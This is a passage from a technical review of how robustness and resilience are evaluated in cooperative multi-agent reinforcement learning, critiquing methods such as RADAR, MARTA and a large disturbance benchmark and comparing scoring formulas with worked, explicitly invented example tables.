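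$$\sum_{i \in D_{\text{pro}}} Q_i \approx \frac{|D_{\text{pro}}|}{N}\, G_{\text{pro}}, \qquad \sum_{j \in D_{\text{ant}}} Q_j \approx -\frac{|D_{\text{pro}}|}{N}\, G_{\text{pro}}$$

where $G_{\text{pro}}$ is the protagonists' return. The fraction is supposed to stop episodes with many protagonists from dominating because of their higher returns. As printed, it does the reverse. If each protagonist contributes 5 points, a full team of four has a target of 20, while a lone protagonist has a target of 5/4, or 1.25. Without the fraction, the targets would be 20 and 5. If the experiments used the printed formula, episodes with few antagonists probably had more influence on training than the uniform draw of ratios suggests.

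Training on many ratios also does not teach an agent the best behaviour for each one. The experiments used feed-forward networks, which have no built-in memory of how a teammate behaved earlier, so an agent may settle on one compromise for all ratios. In the belt example, if a team of four trains with zero to three antagonists equally often, 1/3 of the agents that a protagonist meets are hostile, and the protagonist learns to take the short belt. With one to four antagonists, as the printed rounding rule implies, the share rises to 5/9 and the protagonist learns to take the detour.

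### What happens when RADAR keeps one ratio

To find out what the random ratio contributes, Phan and colleagues trained RADAR at three fixed ratios and compared the variants in the factory, with test ratios of 0 and 1/2:

| Ratio in training | Four agents | Sixteen agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Better on average than 1/2 | Clearly worse than 1/2 |
| 1/2 | Worse on average than 0 | Clearly better than 0 |
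| Single protagonist | Improves fastest, then declines | Improves fastest, then declines |
| Random | At least second best | At least second best |

The best fixed ratio depends on team size, even though the tasks are of the same kind. A developer who tuned the ratio with four agents might therefore choose 0 and do badly with sixteen. RADAR does not need a fixed ratio, and its advantage here is reliability across settings, since a fixed ratio can still match it in a particular setting.

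The single-protagonist variant learned quickly, even though each protagonist network takes part in only one episode in sixteen when there are sixteen agents. This may be because a lone protagonist shares no credit with teammates. The variant's performance later declined, so a tester who stopped training before then would have ranked it too high.

With sixteen agents, ordinary RADAR also beat the variant trained without antagonists in tests without antagonists, even though that variant had trained for exactly this situation. Training under the test conditions therefore does not always give the best result. Practising in smaller groups of protagonists may have made credit assignment easier. If so, some of RADAR's advantage over this variant in tests with antagonists comes from learning the task better, not from preparing for failures.

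### Whether robustness carries over to other disturbances

RADAR's variants differ only in the number of antagonists. Li and colleagues studied a much wider range of disturbances in work presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They used 18 tasks: six with robotic hands, six with swarms of small drones, three in traffic control and three in power grids. They trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO under standard settings and then changed one setting at a time, which gave 34 combinations of algorithm and settings.

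All the teams trained without disturbances. The researchers then tested them under 13 kinds:

| What changes | Kinds of disturbance | Applied to | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, greedy attack, learned attack | One agent or all agents | 6 |
| Actions | Random, greedy or learned harmful actions | One agent or all agents | 6 |
| Environment | Altered properties such as mass or speed | The whole environment | 1 |

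Each disturbance had two tests, one while it lasted and one of the team's recovery from it. Together with the undisturbed test, this makes 27 tests per team. With five random seeds, the total is

$$5 \times 27 \times 18 \times 34 = 82{,}620$$

Li and colleagues call each of these an experiment. There were fewer training runs (3,060) because every team went through all 27 tests.

#### Observations, actions and the environment

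For every pair of disturbances, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between teams' scores under one and their scores under the other. Correlations were significantly lower between disturbances from different categories (observation, action and environment) than between those from the same category. An analysis of variance gave $F(2,153) = 9.53$ for robustness and $F(2,153) = 14.51$ for recovery, both with $p < 0.001$. A good score under noisy actions is thus a poor guide to the score under noisy observations.

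The paper calls the categories "uncorrelated", but its test shows only a lower correlation, which need not be zero. The environment condition also uses the worst of 50 runs with randomly altered properties, and some of these alterations change the reward itself, for example through the penalty for colliding drones. Its scores might therefore correlate less with the others even if the teams coped equally well with all disturbances.

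MADDPG did better under action disturbances, while MAPPO and HAPPO did better under observation disturbances. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's strength to the random noise it adds to actions throughout training to explore. MADDPG trains without antagonists, but this noise resembles a test with random actions. A comparison that used only action disturbances would favour MADDPG.

#### One agent or all agents

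Scores when one agent was disturbed also only weakly predicted scores when all agents were disturbed ($F(1,142) = 4.36$ for robustness and $F(1,142) = 7.00$ for recovery, both with $p < 0.05$).

This evidence is weaker, partly because the tests seem to count each pair of disturbances twice. The figures in brackets imply 156 correlations for the categories and 144 for the number of agents. But thirteen disturbances form only 78 different pairs, and the twelve that target either one agent or all agents form 66. Double counting would explain the first total, and the second would fit if the test also included each disturbance's perfect correlation with itself. Removing the duplicates alone would roughly halve the $F$ values. The difference between categories would remain significant at the 5% level, but the difference between one agent and all agents would not.

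The experiment also changed the strength of the disturbance along with the number of agents disturbed. The strength was 0.1 for all agents and 0.2 for one agent, so a disturbance to actions replaced 10% of all agents' actions or 20% of one agent's. According to the appendix, the learned attack on one agent controlled all of its actions. In the smallest power grid, with six agents, this attack changed one action per step, compared with an average of 0.6 for the attack on all agents. In the largest grid, with 38 agents, the figures were 1 and 3.8. The attack on one agent was therefore heavier than the attack on all agents in the smallest grid but lighter in the largest. Testing both strengths on one agent and on all agents would separate the effect of strength from the effect of the number of agents.

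None of the teams had trained with a disturbance, so the correlations cannot show how far training on one kind of disturbance carries over to other kinds. As evidence on that question, Li and colleagues cite EIR-MAPPO, which trains agents to cope with hostile teammates. Its policies withstood disturbed actions but remained vulnerable to disturbed observations.

### MARTA and faults that shift between training and test

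Mguni and colleagues varied the training and the test faults separately. Their method MARTA extends an existing learning algorithm with a Switcher, which times the faults and picks their targets, and an Adversary, which controls the affected agent. The Switcher maximises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(r_t + c\, f_t\right)\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward, $f_t$ is 1 if a fault occurs at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the cost of a fault. With a high cost, the Switcher saves faults for moments when they do the most harm. In a traffic game, it concentrated them at intersections and at entry and exit points. If the cost approaches zero, it can disturb the team at every step, which tends to make the agents overcautious.

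The paper reports improvements in final return of up to 116.7% in StarCraft, 44.6% in a food-gathering game and 21.4% in a pursuit game. All were measured in tests whose faults followed the same rules as those in training. The largest improvement is also uncertain. It comes from a StarCraft scenario with three soldiers per side, where adding MARTA to VDN raised the average return over three seeds from 2.57 to 5.57, but the standard deviation without MARTA was 3.14.

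Even these matched tests differed between algorithms. In a scenario with five soldiers, the probability of a fault at each step was 0.6 for VDN but 0.2 for QMIX. Comparing each algorithm with its own MARTA version is still valid, but the figures can't show whether VDN or QMIX copes better with faults.

Another experiment compared MARTA with EIR-MAPPO in four environments. When the same agent failed with the same probability in training and test, the two methods performed about equally well. When any agent could fail at any step of the test, MARTA did better in all four environments. For example, it had fewer collisions in the traffic game and caught more targets in the pursuit game.

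The second test is still not neutral. MARTA's Switcher could pick any agent at any step during training, so its teams were probably familiar with faults that move between agents. Changing the environment's own fault process creates a new condition for every method only if none of them generates similar faults itself.

### Other methods and their scenarios

Several recent methods address the problem by training with more varied or more sophisticated attacks. ROMANCE evolves a diverse set of attackers. WALL trains QMIX against the Wolfpack attack. ERNIE instead penalises policies that react strongly to small changes in observations, without an attacker that acts in the environment.

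*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses these three methods as baselines, along with versions of QMIX that were each trained under one attack. One attack has a 30% chance at each step of forcing a random agent to take a random action. In another, an attacker learns to distort observations and receives the negative of the team's reward. Since the QMIX versions share a learning algorithm, differences between them come mainly from the attack used in training.

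The following table compares the disturbances that each method trained with and those in the tests discussed here:

| Method | Disturbance in training | Disturbance in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax and QMixMax | All other agents hostile | Trained antagonists, random agents, cooperative newcomers |
| M3DDPG | Small harmful changes to all other agents' actions | RADAR suite, faults in single agents |
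| ARTS | Antagonists at one fixed ratio | Antagonists at other ratios and from other algorithms |
| RADAR | Antagonists at random ratios | Antagonists at three of these ratios, cooperative newcomers |
| MARTA | Faults in one agent at a time, timed to do harm | Similar faults, faults that move between agents |
| EIR-MAPPO | Hostile teammates | Disturbed observations, faults in fixed or changing agents |
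| ERNIE | Small changes to observations | Disturbed observations, actions and environments |
| ROMANCE | A diverse set of evolving attackers | Attacks on observations and actions |
| WALL | The Wolfpack attack | Attacks on observations and actions |

The tests differ too much to rank all the methods in the table against each other. Even when a method is tested on many disturbances, a good average may come mainly from the few that resemble its training.

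### A matrix of training and test scenarios

A fairer comparison is to train each method separately on several scenarios and test every resulting team on all of them. The results form a matrix. Diagonal cells use the same scenario for training and testing, while the other cells show how well the training carries over to different scenarios. Phan and colleagues produced an early matrix of this kind with the ratio grid in ARTS, although it varied only the ratio of antagonists and the behaviour that came with it.

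The following completion rates are invented. The number before the slash is for method A and the number after it for method B:

| Training scenario | Test: one blocker | Test: half the team hostile | Test: short random faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blocker | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.65 |
| Half the team hostile | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.55 |
| Short random faults | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.65 |

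Method A averages 0.80 on the diagonal and method B 0.70. If $S_m(i,j)$ is the score of method $m$ after training on scenario $i$ and testing on scenario $j$, the average off the diagonal is

$$T_m = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} S_m(i,j)$$

for $K$ scenarios. This gives 0.475 for A and 0.60 for B. An operator who knows exactly which failure to expect should choose A. One who doesn't should choose B, and a general claim of resilience should also rest on the cells off the diagonal.

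The diagonal is still useful as a check. If a method scores badly there, it did not learn to handle the scenario even with practice, so a low score in the rest of that row is weak evidence about transfer. Papers should report the individual cells alongside the average, because an average can hide a scenario that no other training prepares the team for.

The choice of scenarios also affects the result. Training with two antagonists and testing with three counts as off the diagonal, but the two scenarios differ little if the antagonists behave alike. Li and colleagues' findings suggest including different categories of disturbance, such as a hostile agent, a faulty sensor and a changed environment. If most scenarios are variations on a hostile agent, the average will favour methods designed for hostile agents.

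Some methods cannot train under every scenario in the matrix. QMIX can train under any of the attacks, as its versions did in the 2026 comparison, but M3DDPG always assumes worst-case actions from other agents, and RADAR always samples its own adversary ratios. The tester can enter such a method as a single row and mark the test scenarios that its training already covers.

### Held-out scenarios

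When methods come with built-in scenarios, the safest way to compare them is on a held-out scenario, one not used to train or tune any of them. To find one, the tester lists for each method how many agents failed in training, which ones, how they behaved, when the failure began and how long it lasted. A scenario qualifies if it differs from every listed scenario in at least one respect that matters for the task. The lists must include failures that a method generates itself, such as the faults that MARTA's Switcher chooses.

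Testing against antagonists from the same algorithm run with a new random seed is not enough, because they may use the same tactics. Changing the antagonists' behaviour, or when it starts, provides a stronger test. In the factory, for example, an agent could work normally for fifteen steps and then block a belt. This differs from an antagonist that is hostile from the start, because the other agents may have come to rely on the one that blocks the belt.

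Several held-out scenarios are also better than one, because a single scenario may happen to suit a method that never trained on it. For example, MADDPG's exploration noise prepares it for disturbed actions. The tester should choose the scenarios before seeing any results. Once the scenarios are public, later methods can train on them, so comparisons that include those methods need new scenarios.

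### What RADAR's training already covers

The RADAR suite tests antagonists at ratios of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, all of which occur in RADAR's training. The test antagonists also take random positions, stay for the whole episode and work against the team's reward, as in training. For RADAR, the failure sets are therefore close to the diagonal. For COMA, QMIX and IAC, which trained without antagonists, they lie off it:

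| Test scenario in the factory | Covered by RADAR's training | Covered by training of COMA, QMIX and IAC |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonists at 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 | Yes | No |
| Cooperative agents from other runs | No | No |
| An agent that turns hostile after fifteen steps | No | No |
| An agent that stops on a belt | No | No |
| Noise in one agent's observations | No | No |
| A belt that closes during the episode | No | No |

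RADAR's lead in worst-case performance is an advantage for an operator who expects antagonists like those in the suite. The suite includes none of the last four scenarios, so the lead does not show how RADAR would perform in them.

The arrival of cooperative agents from other runs was the only disturbance in the suite that was new to all these methods. In this test, RADAR led only in the 16-agent factory. Such an arrival is not a failure, so the result cannot replace a held-out failure test, but it shows that RADAR's lead does not extend to every kind of change in the team.

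The existing experiments could provide part of a matrix without further training. Phan and colleagues say they ran the whole suite on every approach, but for RADAR's fixed-ratio variants they plot only test ratios of 0 and 1/2. Publishing the scores at 1/4 and 3/4 would show how each variant performs at ratios it was not trained on.

Ordinary RADAR trains at every ratio of antagonists, so new training runs are needed to check whether its resilience depends on having trained with the number of antagonists in the test. A tester could train one version only at ratios below 1/2 and test it at 3/4, then train another only at ratios above 1/2 and test it at 1/4. If both versions did nearly as well as ordinary RADAR, its resilience would not depend on having trained with that number.

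## Scoring performance and resilience separately

Even when every method faces the same test cases, which one ranks first can depend on the scoring formula. One reason is that the number of protagonists changes with the antagonist ratio, so the same score can reflect very different performance.

### Why raw return misleads

Two hypothetical teams of four work in the factory. In the intact team, each agent finishes two of its four tasks. The team earns 8 points and loses 2 in penalties over 50 steps, for a return of 6. In the other team, three antagonists finish nothing, while the lone protagonist finishes all its tasks and reaches an exit at step 30. The protagonist earns 5 points and loses 0.3 in penalties, and the antagonists lose another 1.5. This team's return is lower, at 3.2, even though its only protagonist did everything it could.

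Phan and colleagues warn that such values would let test cases with few antagonists dominate an average. They therefore divide by the number of protagonists. In the factory, the score for test case $c$ is the protagonist completion rate:

$$g_c = \frac{|\{i \in D_{\text{pro}} : \text{tasks}_i = \emptyset\}|}{|D_{\text{pro}}|}$$

The numerator is the number of protagonists with an empty task list. The intact team scores 0 and the lone protagonist scores 1, so the score ranks them in the opposite order from their returns.

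The completion rate ignores partial progress and speed. An agent that finishes three of its four tasks counts the same as one that finishes none, and finishing at step 50 counts the same as finishing at step 20. To show partial progress, a tester can also report the share of their own tasks that the protagonists finished, which is 0.5 for the intact team.

In the predator-prey game, the score is the number of captures per protagonist:

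$$g_c = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{pro}}|} \sum_{\langle i,j \rangle} \mathbf{1}[i \in D_{\text{pro}}]$$

The sum runs over all captures, where $i$ is the predator that moved onto the prey and $j$ is the one within sight. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if $i$ is a protagonist and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by the number of protagonists works less well here because predators compete for prey. Four protagonists share two prey, but a lone protagonist among three antagonists may have both to itself. It also has fewer helpers, so its score could be higher or lower for reasons that have little to do with what it learned. Comparing the two team sizes is easier, since both versions of the game have about 12 grid cells per predator and one prey for every two predators.

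### Ideal, cooperation and worst-case performance

The normalised values feed into three scores. Let $\mathcal{T}_{\text{ideal}}$, $\mathcal{T}_{\text{coop}}$ and $\mathcal{T}_{\text{fail}}$ be the sets of test cases with the team's own members, with cooperative newcomers and with antagonists. Then

$$P_{\text{ideal}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{ideal}}}[g_c], \qquad P_{\text{coop}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{coop}}}[g_c], \qquad P_{\text{worst}} = \min_{c \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{coop}} \cup \mathcal{T}_{\text{fail}}} g_c$$

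where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set. Phan and colleagues do not claim to have invented these measures.

The minimum excludes the ideal case, so worst-case performance can in principle exceed ideal performance. This could happen if a team's own members obstructed one another more than any group of replacements, even the antagonists, obstructed the remaining protagonists. A comparison that reported only $P_{\text{worst}}$ would not show that such a team fails in the ideal case.

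The formula for $P_{\text{worst}}$ applies to a single team, so with several training runs the tester should take each team's minimum first and then average the minimums. Suppose the team from one run scores 0.2 and 0.8 on two test cases, and the team from another scores 0.8 and 0.2. The average of the two minimums is 0.2. Averaging each test case over the runs first gives 0.5 for both cases, which hides each team's serious weakness.

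### One set of results, three winners

The following completion rates are invented. Methods A, B and C each train a team of four:

| Antagonist ratio | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1/4 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 3/4 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Method A works almost perfectly with at most one antagonist and then collapses. B starts lower but loses less, and C is nearly useless throughout. Four common ways to summarise these results put three different methods in first place:

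| Summary | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all protagonists | 0.777 | 0.723 | 0.200 | A |
| Average over the four ratios | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.20 | B |
| Share of ideal performance retained | 0.51 | 0.77 | 1.00 | C |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | B |

The average over all protagonists pools every protagonist from every test. For A, this gives

$$\frac{4 \times 0.98 + 3 \times 0.95 + 2 \times 0.45 + 1 \times 0.10}{4 + 3 + 2 + 1} = 0.777$$

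A test without antagonists contributes four protagonists and a test with three antagonists contributes only one, so the undisturbed case gets four times the weight. This brings back the problem the normalised score was supposed to solve. Averaging over the ratios instead weights them equally and puts B ahead.

The share of ideal performance retained is the average score with antagonists divided by the score without them:

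$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\left(g_{1/4} + g_{1/2} + g_{3/4}\right)}{g_0}$$

Here $g_r$ is the score at ratio $r$. C retains its full score because it scored almost nothing to begin with. Shraga and colleagues' definition of group resilience has the same weakness, since agents that do nothing satisfy it. Measuring the drop as a difference would not help, because C's drop of 0 would still be the smallest.

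Ranking the methods by their lowest score puts B first, but it also puts C above A. An operator is unlikely to prefer C, because four out of five agents fail to finish on an ordinary day. Even worst-case performance, used as the only measure, can therefore favor a useless method.

Whether A or B is better depends on how often agents fail. Suppose three agents fail with probability $p$ and otherwise none do. A's expected completion rate is then $0.98 - 0.88p$ and B's is $0.80 - 0.35p$, so A is better when $p$ is below about 0.34. If at most one agent ever fails, A is always better. Averaging over the four ratios treats them as equally likely, which few operators would assume.

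A comparison should therefore list each method's ideal performance, cooperation performance, score at each antagonist ratio and worst-case performance side by side, and name the test case that produced the worst score. Readers can then see C's weakness in its ideal performance and the ratios at which A collapses. An operator who knows the likely failures can average the scores with suitable weights, whereas a single combined score would use the same weights for everyone.

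### The best achievable score

Dividing by the number of protagonists doesn't make the task equally hard at every ratio. If three antagonists block the only way into the factory, even a perfect protagonist may not finish. Part of B's fall from 0.80 to 0.45 could therefore be unavoidable.

Phan and colleagues' expected best value for the four-agent factory assumes one kind of sabotage, a blocked entry, so a team that faces less effective antagonists could exceed it. Where no one has calculated such a value, the reference team that helps to identify impossible test cases can provide an estimate.

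Suppose the best achievable scores in the example were 1.00, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing the measured scores by them gives:

| Antagonist ratio | Best achievable | A, relative | B, relative | C, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1/4 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| 3/4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

With three antagonists, B comes close to the limit, and it has the most room for improvement when nothing goes wrong. The completion rates alone suggested the opposite. C's relative score doubles even though its agents perform no better, so the relative scores should accompany the completion rates, not replace them.

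It is tempting to use a competing method as the reference, since its scores are already available. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, warn against averaging such ratios because the choice of denominator can change the ranking. This happens with A and B at the ratios 0, 1/4 and 1/2:

| Scores divided by | Average for A | Average for B | First place |
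|---|---|---|---|
| A's scores | 1.000 | 1.005 | B |
| B's scores | 1.056 | 1.000 | A |

The geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three ratios, puts A first in both cases. But Jordan and colleagues point out that it doesn't solve other problems with ratios. For example, an improvement from 0.8 to 0.89 counts about the same as one from 0.9 to 0.99, though in many tasks the last few per cent are the hardest. The best achievable score at least doesn't depend on which methods are compared, provided the tester fixes it beforehand.

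### Mean, minimum and lower quantile

Phan and colleagues chose the minimum because an average could give too much weight to test cases in which a team does especially well. In support, they cite two papers on single-agent reinforcement learning that criticise simple averages, though neither uses a minimum.

#### Weights from a game

Jordan and colleagues object to equal weights because a benchmark may contain many slight variants of one task, which favors methods that suit that task. Four of the 15 environments in their benchmark are versions of a pinball game, so pinball would make up 27% of a plain average. In the RADAR suite, test cases with antagonists would get three quarters of the weight in a plain average, because they make up three of the four sets.

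Their solution first converts each score into a percentile, which is the probability that a reference algorithm would do no better in one training run. It then takes the weights from a game in which one player picks an algorithm to maximise the score and the other picks an environment and a reference algorithm to minimise it. The environments and references that the second player chooses most often in equilibrium get the most weight. The final score is still a weighted average with the same weights for every algorithm, whereas the minimum may come from a different test case for each algorithm.

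In a simplified version of the game, the second player picks only the antagonist ratio. With completion rates, it would always pick 3/4, and A, B and C would score 0.10, 0.45 and 0.20. With relative scores, it would pick 0 about 80% of the time and 3/4 otherwise, and A and B would tie at 0.82. If A were then removed from the comparison, the second player would put all its weight on the ratio 0.

This dependence on the field of competitors is awkward for a shared test suite, because adding a new method could change the scores of all the older ones without anyone retesting them. Jordan and colleagues wanted to measure how well an algorithm does across many environments with little or no tuning. Their approach suits that purpose, but it doesn't measure worst-case performance.

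#### The bottom of the Atari benchmark

The second paper that Phan and colleagues cite is about Atari video games. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, present the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above a human benchmark in all 57 games of a standard collection. They measure each game with the human-normalised score and a capped version:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}, \qquad \text{CHNS} = \max\{\min\{\text{HNS}, 1\}, 0\}$$

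A random agent scores 0 and the human benchmark 1, or 100%. The cap stops a brilliant result in one game from making up for a failure in another. The choice of summary changes the order of the systems considerably:

| Summary over 57 games | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 89.9% |
| 5th percentile | 116.7% | 0.03% |
| Games above the human benchmark | 57 | 51 |

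MuZero scored 27,469% in the game *Beam Rider*, which alone added about 482 percentage points to its mean score, but it did no better than a random agent in *Venture*. Similarly, DeepMind (2020) reported that average scores rose for years, but agents published in 2019 still struggled with the same games as agents from 2012.

This is a good argument against plain averages of scores without an upper limit, such as captures per protagonist. It is a weaker argument against averaging the completion rate, which cannot exceed 1. In an average over the 40 test cases with unfamiliar agents, a single case can add at most 0.025, so no factory result can dominate the average the way *Beam Rider* does. An average can still hide a collapse, as A's results show.

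The 5th percentile of 57 games lies near the third-lowest score, so it describes weak results without depending entirely on the weakest. The invented teams X and Y show how this differs from a minimum. In the 40 test cases, X scores 0.05 once and 0.60 otherwise, while Y scores 0.10 four times and 0.60 otherwise:

| Summary over 40 test cases | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Second-lowest score | 0.60 | 0.10 |
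| Average of the four lowest | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Y scores higher than X only on the minimum, a measure that suits an operator who fears a capable attacker. If failures arise by chance, X is the better team, because they hit its weak spot in one case out of 40, compared with one in ten for Y.

A lower quantile or an average of the lowest scores is also less sensitive than the minimum to a single unlucky test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) criticises reporting even means and medians without their statistical uncertainty, and noise affects a minimum more strongly.

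Whichever summary the tester chooses, it is better to calculate it separately for each antagonist ratio. The lowest scores across the whole suite will often come from the ratio 3/4 because the task is hardest there. A quantile over all 40 cases would then be a poor measure of how well a team performs when it loses one member.

### Performance during and after a disturbance

All the scores so far describe a team while some of its agents are still replaced. Li and colleagues also measure what happens afterwards. Their robustness score is the expected return while a disturbance $u$ lasts, averaged over disturbances from a set $\mathcal{U}$:

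$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \in \mathcal{U},\; s_0}\left[G_0 \mid \pi, u\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the team's joint policy, $s_0$ an ordinary starting state and $G_0$ the discounted return of the whole episode. For recovery, which they call resilience, the episode begins in a state $s_u$ that the disturbance has produced, and no further disturbance follows:

$$J^{\text{recovery}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \in \mathcal{U},\; s_u}\left[\gamma^{t_u} G_{t_u} \mid \pi\right]$$

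where $t_u$ is the time at which the recovery begins and $G_{t_u}$ the discounted return from then on. A tester who uses this formula should leave out the factor $\gamma^{t_u}$. With the factory's discount factor of 0.95, a recovery that begins at step 20 would otherwise count only 36% as much as an identical one that begins at step 0.

If all agents work again after the disturbance, the number of protagonists is the same for every method, but raw return can still be misleading because teams may have different amounts of work left. Suppose an antagonist blocks a factory belt for 20 steps. One team finishes 12 of its 16 tasks during the blockade and the other four afterwards. A second team finishes only four during the blockade and eight of the remaining 12 afterwards. If the recovery score counts only finished tasks, the second team scores 8 and the first scores 4, even though the first team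 was more successful. Dividing by the number of tasks remaining after the blockade corrects this, giving the first team 1.00 and the second 0.67.

The starting states also differ between methods, because Li and colleagues start each recovery episode from the state the team itself reached under the disturbance. A team that withstood the disturbance well may begin its recovery from a better position, so the recovery score partly measures robustness again. A tester can separate recovery from robustness by saving a set of disturbed states and starting every method from all of them. Agents with memory would also need a plausible history for each state. Scores from the team's own disturbed states remain useful because they show what an operator would experience.

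#### Why ideal performance is a poor substitute

If good teams were always robust, a tester could save a lot of work by measuring only performance without disturbances. Li and colleagues checked this with their teams, which had all trained without disturbances. For each disturbance, they calculated the correlation between the teams' performance with and without it. They then compared the strength of these correlations with the share of performance the teams lost under the disturbances.

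The more a disturbance reduced performance, the weaker the correlation became. This trend was close to linear, with $r = 0.85$ for robustness and $r = 0.76$ for recovery (both $p < 0.001$). The link between robustness and recovery was also weak under large disturbances. Ideal performance is therefore a reasonable guide to how a team copes with mild noise, but a poor one for severe failures.

Part of this trend may come from the scores themselves. When a disturbance ruins every team, all of them score close to the lowest possible value, leaving little variation for ideal performance to predict. The correlation would then fall even if the better teams still had a slight advantage. Reporting the spread of scores under each disturbance would help tell the two explanations apart.

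Pooling results from several algorithms can also hide the link between ideal performance and resilience. When actions were disturbed, the overall correlation was weak because MADDPG coped better than MAPPO and HAPPO. Without MADDPG, it rose to at least 0.69. Ideal performance may therefore help in choosing between teams trained with similar algorithms but fail to show which algorithm copes better.

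### The cost of recovery

Two teams can recover equally often but need very different amounts of time and effort. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures this effort for systems that use language models to control simulated household robots. Its recovery cost is

$$C_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r} \frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau_t^*}\, g_t^{\text{rec}}$$

The sum runs from step $t_d$, when the robot leaves its normal course, to step $t_r$, when it returns to an acceptable one. $\Delta\tau_t$ is the duration of a step, and $\tau_t^*$ is its normal duration in a comparable situation. $g_t^{\text{rec}}$ combines the extra planning, the extra movement, and the lost progress or added risk, each compared with undisturbed episodes. $W$ is the normal amount of work left when the trouble began. Ten steps of normal duration, each with an excess of 2, give a value of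 1 if 20 units of work remained, but 4 if only 5 units remained.

The experiments covered 400 household tasks and ten systems. Disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3. Some systems with similar success rates had very different costs:

| System | Success rate | Recovery cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 |

Reflexion and CoPAL had almost equal success rates, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times CoPAL's, a difference that success rates alone would hide. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost of all ten systems but also one of the lowest success rates. The formula needs a step at which the robot is back on course, so it cannot assign a complete cost to a disturbance from which the robot never recovers. A low recovery cost is therefore as ambiguous as C's perfect retention and should be reported with the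 success rate.

Improving one measure can make another worse. A change meant to help the planner cope with severe disturbances raised average task completion from 0.833 to 0.917, but it also raised the recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. A score combining the two could have improved or worsened, depending on the weights.

The full measure is hard to transfer to MARL because it relies on typical values for many situations and partly on a language model's judgement of the robot's progress. A simpler version would be enough for the factory. The tester could run each episode twice from the same starting state, once with a temporary blockade and once without, and record how many protagonists finish in each run. For those that finish both times, the tester would also record how many more steps they need after the blockade. The tester would also need to report the share that finish alongside the delay,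 because otherwise a team in which only the luckiest agents finish could seem to recover quickly.

### Failure thresholds

Some tests report how often a team fails instead of how well it does on average. This requires a threshold below which an episode counts as a failure. Gross and colleagues derive the threshold from the rewards of the team under test:

$$\theta = \mu - k\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean reward of the team in ordinary episodes, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $k$ sets the severity. They use $k = 2$ to describe how robust each team is.

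With this rule, a better team has to meet a higher standard. Suppose a strong factory team averages 18 points with a standard deviation of 1, and a weak one averages 8 points with a standard deviation of 3. Their failure thresholds are 16 and 2 points, so a 10-point episode is a failure for the strong team but a good result for the weak one. If an antagonist pushed both teams down to 5 points, only the strong team would appear to have failed.

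Erratic behaviour also lowers the threshold. If a team's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 20, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 5.8. The threshold, two standard deviations below the mean, is then about -1.5, so the team never fails. For any distribution, at most 20% of episodes fall that far below the mean, so no team, however bad, can fail more often than that in the ordinary episodes used to set its threshold.

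Gross and colleagues report failure rates between 0% and 5.6% for their teams in different environments. Because the shape of each team's reward distribution affects these rates, they consider the rule unsuitable for comparing their testing methods. For that comparison, they set the threshold at the 5th percentile of each team's rewards under random testing. Random testing then finds failures in about 5% of episodes by construction, or somewhat more where many episodes earn the same reward (8.6% in one environment).

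A fixed rate of 5% shows whether another testing method finds more failures in the same team. It can't be used to compare teams, because a strong and a weak team both start at 5%. To compare training methods, the tester needs to derive one threshold from the task, set it before seeing the results, and use it for every method.

#### The highest ratio a team can withstand

A shared threshold also lets researchers measure how much disturbance a team can take. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* calls this stress capacity. It scores task progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety as ratios against their required levels, then averages the lowest ratios. Stress capacity is the highest severity at which this average still meets the requirement. The paper describes a strict minimum as too rigid and uses the average instead, but this also allows a system to miss one requirement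 slightly if it exceeds another.

In the factory, the tester could require a certain completion rate and look for the highest antagonist ratio at which a team reaches it. A higher ratio is not always harder, so the team should also meet the requirement at every lower ratio. For methods A, B and C, this gives:

| Required completion rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | None |
| 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/2 | None |
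| 0.9 | 1/4 | None | None |

C gets no credit under this measure because it fails every requirement even without antagonists. The ranking of A and B depends on the requirement, so the tester should either justify one requirement based on the task or report results for several.

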